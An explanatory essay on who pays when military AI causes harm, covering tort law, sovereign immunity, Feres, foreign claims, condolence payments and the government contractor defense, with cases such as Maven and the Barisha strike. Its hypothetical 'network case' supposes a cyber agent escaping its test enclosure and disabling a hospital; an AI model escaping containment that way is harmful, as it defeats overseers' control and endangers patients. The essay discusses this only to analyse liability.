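# Who pays when military AI causes harm: contractor immunity, government indemnity and the incentive to build safeguards

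## The parties, the legal routes and three test cases

When a military uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system that contributes to a death, an injury or the destruction of property, the cost may fall on the victim, the government whose forces used the system, a company that built it, or an insurer. The rules that decide who pays are mostly older than modern AI. They consist of ordinary injury compensation law, special protections for governments and their suppliers, and contracts in which a government agrees to pay a supplier's losses. The United States developed its protections for suppliers largely around weapons, nuclear technology and anti-terrorism equipment, and courts have hardly begun to test them on AI.

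Who pays also affects how much harm happens. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them by building safeguards such as testing, refusals, monitoring, human approval steps or a shutdown control. If it doesn't expect to pay, that reason may weaken, although the company may still care about its reputation or its next contract.

### From developer to victim

Military AI is a hard case because the people who control a system, the people who understand it best and the people it injures are different. The military decides where to use the system, against whom and under what supervision. The developer, the company that trains or builds the model, shaped how the system behaves. Koesters and Lemons write in *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, a note from the law firm Baker Donelson, that the contractor typically understands an AI system's failure modes better than the government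 customer does. The victim has no contract with either the military or the developer.

Between developer and military there is often another company, the prime contractor, which holds the military contract and may build the developer's model into its own product. The chain then looks like this:

developer → (license or subcontract) → prime contractor → (military contract) → military unit → (no contract) → victim

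The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, is one example. The data company Palantir is its prime software integrator, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Its language model was Claude, developed by Anthropic. The system is used by combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. A Pentagon official said at a conference that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

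Computer-vision models scan drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around a possible target. In one interface, a user selects the box, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. Language models work alongside these tools. A former Maven official quoted by CSIS said that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them and help analysts develop courses of action. If the strike hits the wrong people, the fault could lie with the vision model, the language model, Palantir's integration, the data feed or the person who ordered it. Abou-Elias and Mauldin, in *(AI)mageddon*, call this an "obscured chain of responsibility".

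The companies in the chain also change. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were about to finish moving classified work to other models. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that, a month later, Palantir's technology chief said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", with no operational impact.

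This dispute affects liability in two ways. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's position that it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The fewer such constraints there are, the less a developer can do to prevent a dangerous use, and the stronger its argument that the military should be held responsible. The swap also means that a prime contractor can change the model while its users keep the same platform, so an injured person who wants to sue the developer may first have to find out which model was running that day on a classified network.

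Some chains are shorter, as when the Pentagon engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google directly in July 2025 to prototype AI agents. In others, the developer is far removed from the weapon. Toh and Ayoub describe an entry in a drone-swarm contest, led by the software company Applied Intuition, that would use an OpenAI model only to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.

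### What a tort claim is

People who have no contract with the party that hurt them normally sue in tort. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognized harm to a person or property. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. It aims to compensate the injured and deter harmful conduct. A successful plaintiff can recover compensatory damages and, in egregious cases, punitive damages.

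The missing contract is therefore not an obstacle in itself. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the duty to take reasonable care does not come from contract and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

Negligence is the most general kind of tort claim. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff a recognized injury. Suppose a developer never checked whether its target-recognition model could tell a farm truck from a military one, and a misidentification led to a death. A plaintiff would argue that a careful developer would have checked, and that the check would have prevented the death. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link was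 direct enough for the defendant to have reasonably anticipated the result. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an insurance trade article, Douglas argues that AI strains the traditional rules on foreseeability and causation because models are opaque and fail in unpredictable ways.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of a neighbor whose dynamite showers you with rubble or whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The law reserves this treatment for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are slow to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous. Courts also usually decline to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once it has left the maker's hands, and this may well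 apply to a model handed over to a military customer.

Product liability concerns defective goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes it as a manufacturer's or seller's liability for injury to "a buyer or third party", so bystanders can sue as well as customers. The plaintiff generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that in practice the standard varies by state and often resembles negligence.

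It is unsettled whether software counts as a product, but the most common answer so far is that it does only when it is part of a physical object. An autonomous truck therefore easily qualifies, but a model that analysts query over a network may not. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers, partly because product liability is hard to apply to models that a developer uses internally or opens only to selected customers.

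Claims against the government follow a separate path, the Federal Tort Claims Act, in which Congress sets out when people may sue the United States in tort. War complicates claims against any party. "You don't really have liability in war," the philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Asaro pointed out that the US military could still sue a supplier over a bad product, but a person wrongly targeted is in a very different position.

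### Who pays a $100 million loss

Four devices change the outcome of a tort claim, and people often lump them together as "protection".

- **Immunity** is a rule that defeats the victim's claim, so that nobody pays under it. The word here also covers defenses with the same effect, such as the government contractor defense, which can shield a company that built equipment to specifications the government approved.
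- **A liability cap** lets the claim succeed but limits the amount.
- **Insurance** is a contract in which a company pays a premium and the insurer pays covered losses, usually above a deductible and up to a limit.
- **Indemnity** is a promise by one party to pay another's losses or legal liabilities. The promisor here is usually the government, which in the United States can agree to cover contractors for risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous.

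Suppose a faulty system causes $100 million of harm and, without any protection, a court would hold the developer liable for all of it. Excluding legal fees and premiums, the loss divides as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Victims bear | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, and the developer can pay | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| No protection, and the developer has only $40 million | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
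| Immunity | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of $25 million | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance with a $10 million deductible and a $60 million limit | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Indemnity for everything above the first $10 million | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The developer fares about the same under immunity and this indemnity, paying nothing under the first and $10 million under the second, but the two have opposite effects on victims. The $10 million in the last row is the retained layer, the first part of a loss, which the indemnified company or its insurer must still pay.

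Insurance and indemnity also require a liability to transfer, so neither applies if immunity has already defeated the claim. Weil and Arnold (2025) made a related point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which comments on a state AI report that had suggested insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. They replied that insurance likely will not work without liability.

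These arrangements can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Under the indemnity in the last row, the developer loses $10 million whether the accident costs $10 million or $100 million, so damages give it no reason to keep a small accident from becoming a large one.

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, so liability beyond its assets does not deter it. The developer with $40 million loses $40 million whether an accident causes $100 million or $1 billion in damage.

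The two problems are similar because in both the company's own loss is capped at a fixed amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists tools insurers use to fight moral hazard: they leave the customer part of the loss, price each customer's risk individually, monitor behavior, and refuse cover to those who will not follow safety standards. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, so readers may discount the optimism a little, but the tools are standard. A government that grants an indemnity can choose whether to use them.

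### The strike case

An American unit fighting abroad uses targeting software from a prime contractor, and the software contains a developer's AI model. The software misidentifies a civilian vehicle as military, an officer reviews and approves the identification, and an air strike kills the people in the vehicle. Their relatives, who are not American, want compensation.

The officer's approval puts a human decision between the software's error and the deaths, but it may not have been much of a check. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets may become too willing to defer to the AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September 2026. In Iran, according to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to recommend,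 locate and rank hundreds of targets, and to evaluate whether striking them was legal.

Another question is what counts as a reasonable mistake. *Responsible AI Symposium*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, describes a hypothetical case in which a human and an AI component each mistake a school for an enemy command post. It leaves open whether the same mistake could be reasonable for the human but unreasonable for the machine.

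### The training case

Soldiers are exercising alongside an autonomous vehicle on a base in the United States in peacetime. A fault in its driving software keeps it from detecting a soldier in its path, and it runs over and kills the soldier. The family wants to sue. The death happens at home and involves no enemy or targeting decision, and the software is part of a physical product. But the victim served in the same military that bought the vehicle and ordered the exercise.

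The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for 2026, so soldiers will spend more time near such machines. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones sent to Ukraine by American start-ups were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam.

### The network case

A military unit is testing a cyber agent, an AI system that plans and carries out operations on computer networks by itself. The test environment is supposed to be closed, but the agent escapes, spreads through the internet and disables the network of a civilian hospital in the United States. Some patients come to harm because their treatment stops. The hospital pays to restore its systems and loses weeks of revenue.

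In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes their test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company that ran the test might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. But in the network case, the developer built the agent and the military built the enclosure, so each can blame the other's work for the failure.

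The losses also differ. Negligence law readily recognizes injuries to patients, but courts are less willing to accept negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue.

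## Step one: can the victim recover from the government?

Under the rule of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent, even when it seems the natural defendant because its military chose the system and gave the orders. For most of American history, people injured by careless federal employees had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill for compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 replaced most of those bills with a general consent to tort suits, subject to a list of exceptions. Several exceptions cover military activities, and most victims of military AI will face at least one.

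### What the Act allows

The United States must pay for negligent or wrongful acts its employees commit in the course of their work if a private person would have to pay under the law of the place where the act occurred. The claimant must first file with the responsible agency within two years, and can sue once the agency refuses the claim or lets six months pass without deciding it. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

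The Act makes the government liable only for the conduct of its employees. An AI model is not an employee, and the company that built it normally isn't either, because the Act excludes independent contractors. The claimant has to identify a government employee who was careless, such as an officer who approved an identification without looking at it or an official who skipped a test. If the only mistake lies in the training data, the government can argue that the developer was at fault.

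Victims cannot rely on strict liability either. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to hold the United States strictly liable for a sonic boom from military aircraft, because the Federal Tort Claims Act requires negligent or wrongful conduct. A ruling that running some AI systems is abnormally dangerous would therefore help claimants suing companies but not those suing the Pentagon.

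### The exceptions

The broadest exception preserves immunity for a "discretionary function", even when the official abuses that discretion. Under the test from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy dictated what the official had to do. If not, the court asks whether the official's choice was the kind that involves policy judgment, such as a trade-off between cost, speed and safety. Berkovitz was an infant who caught polio from a vaccine. The family's suit could go ahead because they alleged that regulators had licensed the vaccine without test data that the law required.

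Buying a targeting system with a known error rate, or fielding it without a second reviewer, is probably a protected choice, even if it is unwise. Skipping a test that a binding regulation requires is not protected, so the government is most exposed to liability where it has set itself strict safety rules.

The combatant activities exception covers claims arising from combat "during time of war". In the leading example, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which carried the computerized Aegis air defense system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the families' suit, holding that the exception applies without a declaration of war and covers mistakes as well as intended killings. Contractors have tried to claim protection under the same exception.

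Another exception bars any claim "arising in a foreign country". Lower courts used to allow some of these suits when the careless decision happened in the United States. The Supreme Court ended that in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), holding that the place of the injury determines whether the exception applies. The exception therefore covers a missile strike in Iraq even if engineers trained the model in California and officers reviewed its output in Florida.

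### Soldiers and the Feres rule

Soldiers face a bar to suing the government that the Supreme Court created, not Congress. Rudolph Feres died in a barracks fire, and his executor alleged that the Army should have known the heating plant was unsafe. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Court rejected that suit and two others over military surgery. According to a Pentagon notice in the Federal Register (2021), active-duty personnel may not sue the government for injuries they suffer incident to service, which generally means while on active duty.

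The Court reasoned that private law had nothing comparable to the relationship between a soldier and the Army, and that Congress had already provided benefits for injured soldiers. Later decisions added the concern that judges would second-guess military orders. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the case was wrongly decided, and Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly urged the Court to reconsider it.

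Congress made one exception in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which lets service members file administrative claims for malpractice in certain military medical facilities. The Pentagon pays substantiated claims under $100,000, and the Treasury reviews and pays larger ones. The scheme might cover a service member harmed because a military doctor relied on a faulty diagnostic AI, but it would not cover one injured by a driverless truck.

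Instead of suing, injured service members and the survivors of those killed usually rely on benefits that do not depend on fault. The Department of Defense's *Payments on Behalf of Deceased Members* (2025) sets the death gratuity at $100,000. Survivors may also receive up to $500,000 from the life insurance that most service members carry, and monthly payments from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Injured veterans receive monthly disability compensation that rises with the severity of the disability. These payments are faster and more certain than damages. But because they are the same whether the Army was blameless or reckless, they put no particular pressure on whoever approved the equipment.

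*Feres* also limits what companies can recover from the government. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), a pilot sued both the government and the maker of an ejection system that malfunctioned in flight. The maker asked the government to reimburse anything it had to pay. The Supreme Court refused, since reimbursement would have made the government pay indirectly for a soldier's injury. A developer that pays a soldier's family therefore can't use tort law to recover the money from the military, and needs a promise of reimbursement in its contract.

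### What foreign civilians can get

The Foreign Claims Act of 1942 lets military claims commissions pay people abroad for harm from noncombat activities. A typical case is an army truck that hits a pedestrian. Commissions can settle claims up to $100,000, and larger claims go through a further procedure. No court reviews the result.

The Act excludes harm that results directly or indirectly from American combat. An exception that may matter for autonomous aircraft allows claims for accidents or malfunctions that occur while an aircraft is preparing for, flying to or returning from a combat mission. A family may therefore have a claim if a drone's navigation software fails on the way home and the drone falls on their house, but not if its targeting software picks out the house by mistake.

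That leaves the ex gratia payment, a voluntary payment that expresses sympathy and admits no legal duty. For years this money came mostly from a reconstruction fund for Iraq and Afghanistan. The Department of Defense (2010) sent Congress a report on whether uniform rules for these payments were feasible, and in 2019 Congress created a separate legal basis for them in section 1213 of its defense act for 2020. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*, the section authorizes $3 million a year, and Congress has extended it through 2033.

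The Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* let commanders decide whether to pay. An authorized commander can approve up to $5,000 for each person killed or injured, certain higher commanders can approve up to $15,000, and anything above that needs the approval of the head of the regional command or a designee. The payments are mainly meant to keep the support of the local population. The regulations forbid using them to compensate people for the value of what they lost or to get around the combat exclusion.

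The Pentagon's interim rules also bar payments to residents of a country whose population as a whole is at war with the United States. Congress has since dropped a separate condition that recipients be "friendly to the United States". The Pentagon planned to replace the rules by February 2022, but commanders were still relying on them in 2026.

The payments have been small. Lawfare, a site on national security law, counted 1,580 of them from 2015 to 2019, worth just under $4.9 million in total, or about $3,100 each on average. All but six went to Afghans.

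More recently, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has not paid even for deaths it accepts causing. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) accepts that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. For each strike it records that a payment was "not appropriate", without giving a reason. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), by Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, adds that most of the 80 people killed in one strike worked at the port it hit. At $5,000 a death, payments for all 153 people would have cost $765,000, about a quarter of the annual authorization, so a lack of money does not appear to be the reason.

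### Claims between states

International law requires compensation for some wartime harm, but mostly between governments. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state owes compensation when its armed forces violate the laws of war. Killing civilians is not always a violation, since an attacker who took feasible precautions may have made a lawful mistake. The Department of Defense maintains that the United States has no obligation to compensate people for injuries from its lawful combat operations.

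Even after a clear violation, the claim normally belongs to the victim's government, which may have reasons not to press it. Somalia's government, for example, depends on American military support. Iran, by contrast, sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Flight 655. The two countries settled in 1996, with $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians aboard. Victims can seldom recover through their own courts instead, because states are generally immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in a conflict.

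Outside the United States, suing the attacking state in its own courts has had mixed results. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims from relatives of Afghans killed in an air strike that a German colonel called in on two fuel tankers near Kunduz. But in 2022 a court in The Hague found that the Netherlands had unlawfully bombed a residential compound in Afghanistan in 2007 and owed the claimants compensation. A Dutch version of the strike case might therefore go differently if the relatives could show that the attack was unlawful.

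### The Barisha strike

One night in 2019, a 35-year-old farm laborer named Barakat was riding home with two friends through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 meters from where American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, reports that computer vision from Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind today's Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, tore off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

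The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After the broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the joint version of the investigation published in the Intercept, notes that Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. This information took seven years to come out, but claimants have two years to file under either the Federal Tort Claims Act or the Foreign Claims Act.

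It is also hard to say what the software did wrong. There really was a vehicle, and the public accounts do not explain why the commander treated it as hostile or whether the software gave any reason to do so. The developer could say its product worked as designed, and the government could say the commander made a reasonable decision in the middle of a raid.

### Why AI's part is so hard to prove

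Airwars' records for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept article, gives these figures for the two years before and the two years after that date.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
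| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.4 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That leaves about 19 deaths, and AI is only one possible explanation for them. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Authority to approve strikes also moved further down the chain of command, and the military made more use of private contractors.

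Maven may have contributed to the extra strikes, since it was partly meant to find more targets faster. The Intercept does not claim to settle this, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures still weigh against the claim that AI made targeting in Somalia safer, and the investigation found no evidence to support that claim.

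The military itself may not know whether AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped identify targets for that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the military acknowledged the death and sent the family a letter of condolence, though his brother says no payment came. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that the targeting process had used AI, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they have not examined the targeting technology.

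A family has to get the military to acknowledge the death before AI's role comes up. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from American action there since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while American forces had confirmed five.

A lawsuit may not produce the missing records. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which established the modern state secrets privilege, was a suit under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Three civilian observers had died when a bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and their widows wanted the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal to hand it over.

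In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons sought some of the same facts when they called for inspectors general to investigate two reported failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). In one, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographic data in a strike on Minab, Iran. In the other, the military aborted an interdiction after material that AI may have invented got into an intelligence report. The senators also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures.

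The Minab strike hit a girls' school on February 28, and Iranian authorities have reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reported that as of July the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion or explained AI's exact role.

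In their letter, the senators also criticized a Pentagon strategy that they said treats governance requirements as obstacles to faster adoption of AI. If the strategy leads to fewer requirements, victims could find it harder to recover from the government, because under the discretionary function test they need to show that an official broke a mandatory rule.

### The three test cases

In the strike case, the relatives have almost no way to recover. Their claim arises in a foreign country and from combat, either of which defeats it under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Foreign Claims Act also excludes it. A commander might offer them several thousand dollars per death, but in Yemen nobody made such an offer for 153 accepted deaths. Their own government could choose to take up the case, but it would need to show that the attack was unlawful.

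The exceptions for combat and foreign claims do not apply to the family in the training case, because the soldier died on an American base in peacetime. *Feres* still bars their suit, and they receive the standard benefits. If the vehicle had killed a civilian visitor instead, the visitor's family could sue. They might well win if a safety operator had ignored a mandatory checklist, but would probably lose if they argued that the Army should have bought a better vehicle.

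The network case is the most promising. The patients are civilians in the United States, the unit was running a test, and *Feres* does not apply. The discretionary function exception should not protect the government if a binding security rule required the unit to cut the test environment off from the internet and a technician left a connection open. It probably would if officers weighed the risks and chose a cheaper enclosure. The hospital's claim for lost revenue would face the same state-law resistance to compensating purely economic losses as in a private suit. If the agent had shut down a hospital in Toronto instead, the foreign-country exception would have barred a suit under the Tort Claims Act, and the hospital would have had to apply to a military claims commission.

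Many of these people can sue only a company. A developer has no sovereign immunity of its own, and neither *Feres* nor the foreign-country exception directly protects it. A plaintiff suing a company can generally ask for a jury and punitive damages, and can argue that the product was defective without identifying a careless federal employee. The soldier's family and the strike victims' relatives have a reason to sue the developer even if they think the military was more to blame.

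## Step two: product claims against the developer and the government contractor defense

A soldier who cannot sue the Army can sue the company that built the Army's equipment "under some conditions" (Wright, 2026, *When You Are Injured on Active Duty*). These are ordinary state-law claims for negligence and product liability. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tort law almost certainly already applies to the developers of the most capable AI systems for at least some harms.

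But military suppliers can use the government contractor defense, which most civilian suppliers lack. It can defeat a claim that equipment was dangerously designed, even if the design was careless and the victim did nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report on autonomous weapons, listed immunity for military manufacturers among the obstacles to holding them accountable. How far the defense protects AI suppliers depends on a test that the Supreme Court set out in a case about a military helicopter.

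### The escape hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that built the helicopter, on two theories. The first was that Sikorsky had caused the crash by defectively repairing the automatic flight control system. The second was that it had defectively designed the escape hatch, which opened outward, so water pressure would hold it shut in a submerged helicopter, and had a handle obstructed by other equipment. The jury awarded $725,000 without specifying which theory it accepted.

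An appeals court reversed. It found no proof that Sikorsky's repair, rather than the Navy's work, had caused the malfunction, and it held that a "military contractor defense" protected the company from liability for the hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court recognized such a defense by five votes to four.

Congress had never enacted a government contractor defense, so Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on federal common law, the rules that federal judges make in a few areas of "uniquely federal interests". The Court held that military procurement is such an area. Even there, federal law preempts (displaces) state law only if state law is in "significant conflict" with the federal interest.

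The opinion uses examples to explain what counts as a conflict. If the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state rule requiring a certain safety feature creates no conflict, because the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and the rule. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no real interest in that feature, so the order shouldn't protect the manufacturer. Boyle's case was different because the contract called for the hatch that, according to the father, Virginia law forbade.

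The appeals court had based the defense on *Feres*, the rule that stops soldiers from suing the government. The Supreme Court thought this basis was both too broad and too narrow. It would protect the maker of a stock helicopter whenever the victim was a soldier, but would not stop a civilian from suing the maker of a fighter jet over engine noise that the military had accepted. The Court instead based the defense on the discretionary function exception, which protects the government's own policy choices. Choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness. If a jury makes the contractor pay for that choice, it is overriding the government's judgment, and the contractor would pass the cost on in its prices.

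A contractor therefore escapes state-law liability for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. **Approval.** The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. **Conformity.** The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. **Warning.** The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

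The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether Sikorsky met the conditions. That is normally a question for the jury, and the Court could not tell whether the appeals judges had decided the facts themselves, so it asked them to clarify.

### The dissent

Justice William Brennan, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the defense would protect companies from liability for decisions that nobody in government had really made. Approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to spot it. He added that the defense would apply to claims by any victim, including children on the beach if the helicopter had crashed there.

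Brennan pointed out that if the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out, the family would have had a claim against the same company under a federal statute, the Death on the High Seas Act, which has no explicit contractor defense. It is hard to see why a Virginia lawsuit conflicts with a federal interest when Congress provides a similar one a little farther offshore. The majority replied only that the outcome under the Act might be the same, and declined to decide the question.

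The dissenters mainly objected to judges making the rule at all. Contractors had asked Congress for protection for years without getting it. Scalia, the rule's author, usually opposed judge-made federal law, and *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) notes that numerous critics have pointed out the inconsistency.

Contractors see the defense as a matter of fairness. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2023), written with other industry groups, argues that without the defense, manufacturers would be liable for giving the government what it asked for. It also argues that a risk unacceptable in a consumer product may be acceptable in a weapon. These arguments are persuasive when an official understood the risk and accepted it, but when no official considered the risk, a court has no military judgment to respect. Most of the later cases are about telling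 these situations apart.

### What counts as approval

The Fifth Circuit's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010) shows that substantial government involvement in a contractor's work can still be too little to establish the defense. The Army Corps of Engineers hired Washington Group International, an engineering company, to clean up an industrial site beside a New Orleans canal. The company dug out buried structures and refilled the holes. After Hurricane Katrina broke through levees near the work, flood victims sued, arguing that the company had used poor fill and packed it badly, which let water seep under the levees.

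The Corps had reviewed the company's plans in detail, exchanged comments with it, and suggested using soil from the site to save money. The appeals court still found the specifications too loose. The fill only had to be clean, uncontaminated and free of debris, which allowed clay, sand, crushed stone and many other materials. The Corps set no density standard for packing the soil, and the plan stated that "no compaction testing will be required".

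The company argued that leaving these details open was itself a decision by the Corps. The court thought this absurd, because the government could then "precisely" approve a vague contract and protect everything the contractor did under it. The defense amounts to saying "the Government made me do it", but the Corps had not made the company choose that soil or that method.

The ruling also requires separate approval for each feature, so precise specifications for one part of a project do not protect the contractor's work on the rest. But the specifications need not mention the danger itself. If the Corps had specified the soil type and packing method, the company could have passed this part of the test even if no one had discussed seepage.

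Precise specifications aren't enough if an official simply signs them at the end of a process the contractor ran alone. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1246. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction with notes on the case law, quotes a federal appeals decision, *Getz v. Boeing* (2011), as requiring that approval come from a "continuous exchange" between contractor and government. Meetings, design reviews and joint tests are good evidence of that exchange.

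Loose specifications can also become sufficient later, if the government reorders a product knowing about its defect. In the Second Circuit's *Lewis v. Babcock Industries, Inc.* (1993), an Air Force pilot ejected from a malfunctioning F-111 in its crew module, which came down by parachute. A corroded steel cable snapped, and the hard landing injured the pilot's spine. The Air Force had originally specified the cable's size and strength but not its material. In 1980, it found that the cables rusted when their plastic coating was cut, but it told maintenance crews to be careful and ordered the same cable again.

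The court held that reordering the part while knowing about the defect amounted to approval, and it protected all three companies in the supply chain, including the subcontractor that made the cable. It drew on an earlier helicopter case, *Dowd v. Textron* (1986), in which the Army kept using a rotor system after at least 46 incidents. The judges in *Dowd* worried that a manufacturer would have less reason to propose safer versions if it remained permanently liable for its original mistake.

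A specification that describes only performance can still be precise enough for the defense. In *Kase v. Metalclad*, according to Justia's *California Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the Navy set detailed performance and testing requirements for insulation on nuclear submarines. The requirements did not mention asbestos, but only insulation containing asbestos could meet them, and only one product was on the Navy's approved list. The defense succeeded. The requirements left the supplier no real choice, whereas the Corps had left the New Orleans contractor many choices.

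### Badly made products and missing warnings

The defense protects designs, so it does not help a company that builds a good design badly. Courts apply this limit through the conformity condition, and the test in *Getz*, as the Judicial Council of California reports it, is whether the alleged defect exists independently of the design. A hatch that opens outward on every helicopter is a design fault, but if one hatch jams because a worker fitted it crookedly, that helicopter did not conform. Without evidence of such a flaw, a contractor can show conformity by showing that the government was extensively involved in developing and testing the product, then widely accepted and used it.

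Failure to warn is a separate claim. A plaintiff may accept that the Army chose the design and still argue that the manufacturer should have warned users of a danger. Government approval of the design doesn't defeat this claim because, as the Second Circuit explains, a federal contract requirement displaces only a parallel state-law requirement. The company must show that the government also controlled the warnings. A developer could therefore defeat a claim about the design of a vehicle's vision system but lose one about an operator manual that never mentions the system's poor performance in fog.

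That duty is owed to users, whereas the defense's warning condition concerns what the company told the government. Under the California case law, a company can meet this condition by telling the government about the known dangers that were "substantial enough", or by showing that the government already knew about them.

### Products that anyone can buy

Courts disagree about whether the defense covers ordinary commercial goods bought by the military. In a group of asbestos cases in 1992, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the defense does not apply to goods that commercial users can readily buy in substantially similar form. California's state appeals courts have rejected this view of the defense as too narrow. They allow the defense for a product made to military specifications and used for qualities that serve a military purpose,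 even if the maker also sells it commercially.

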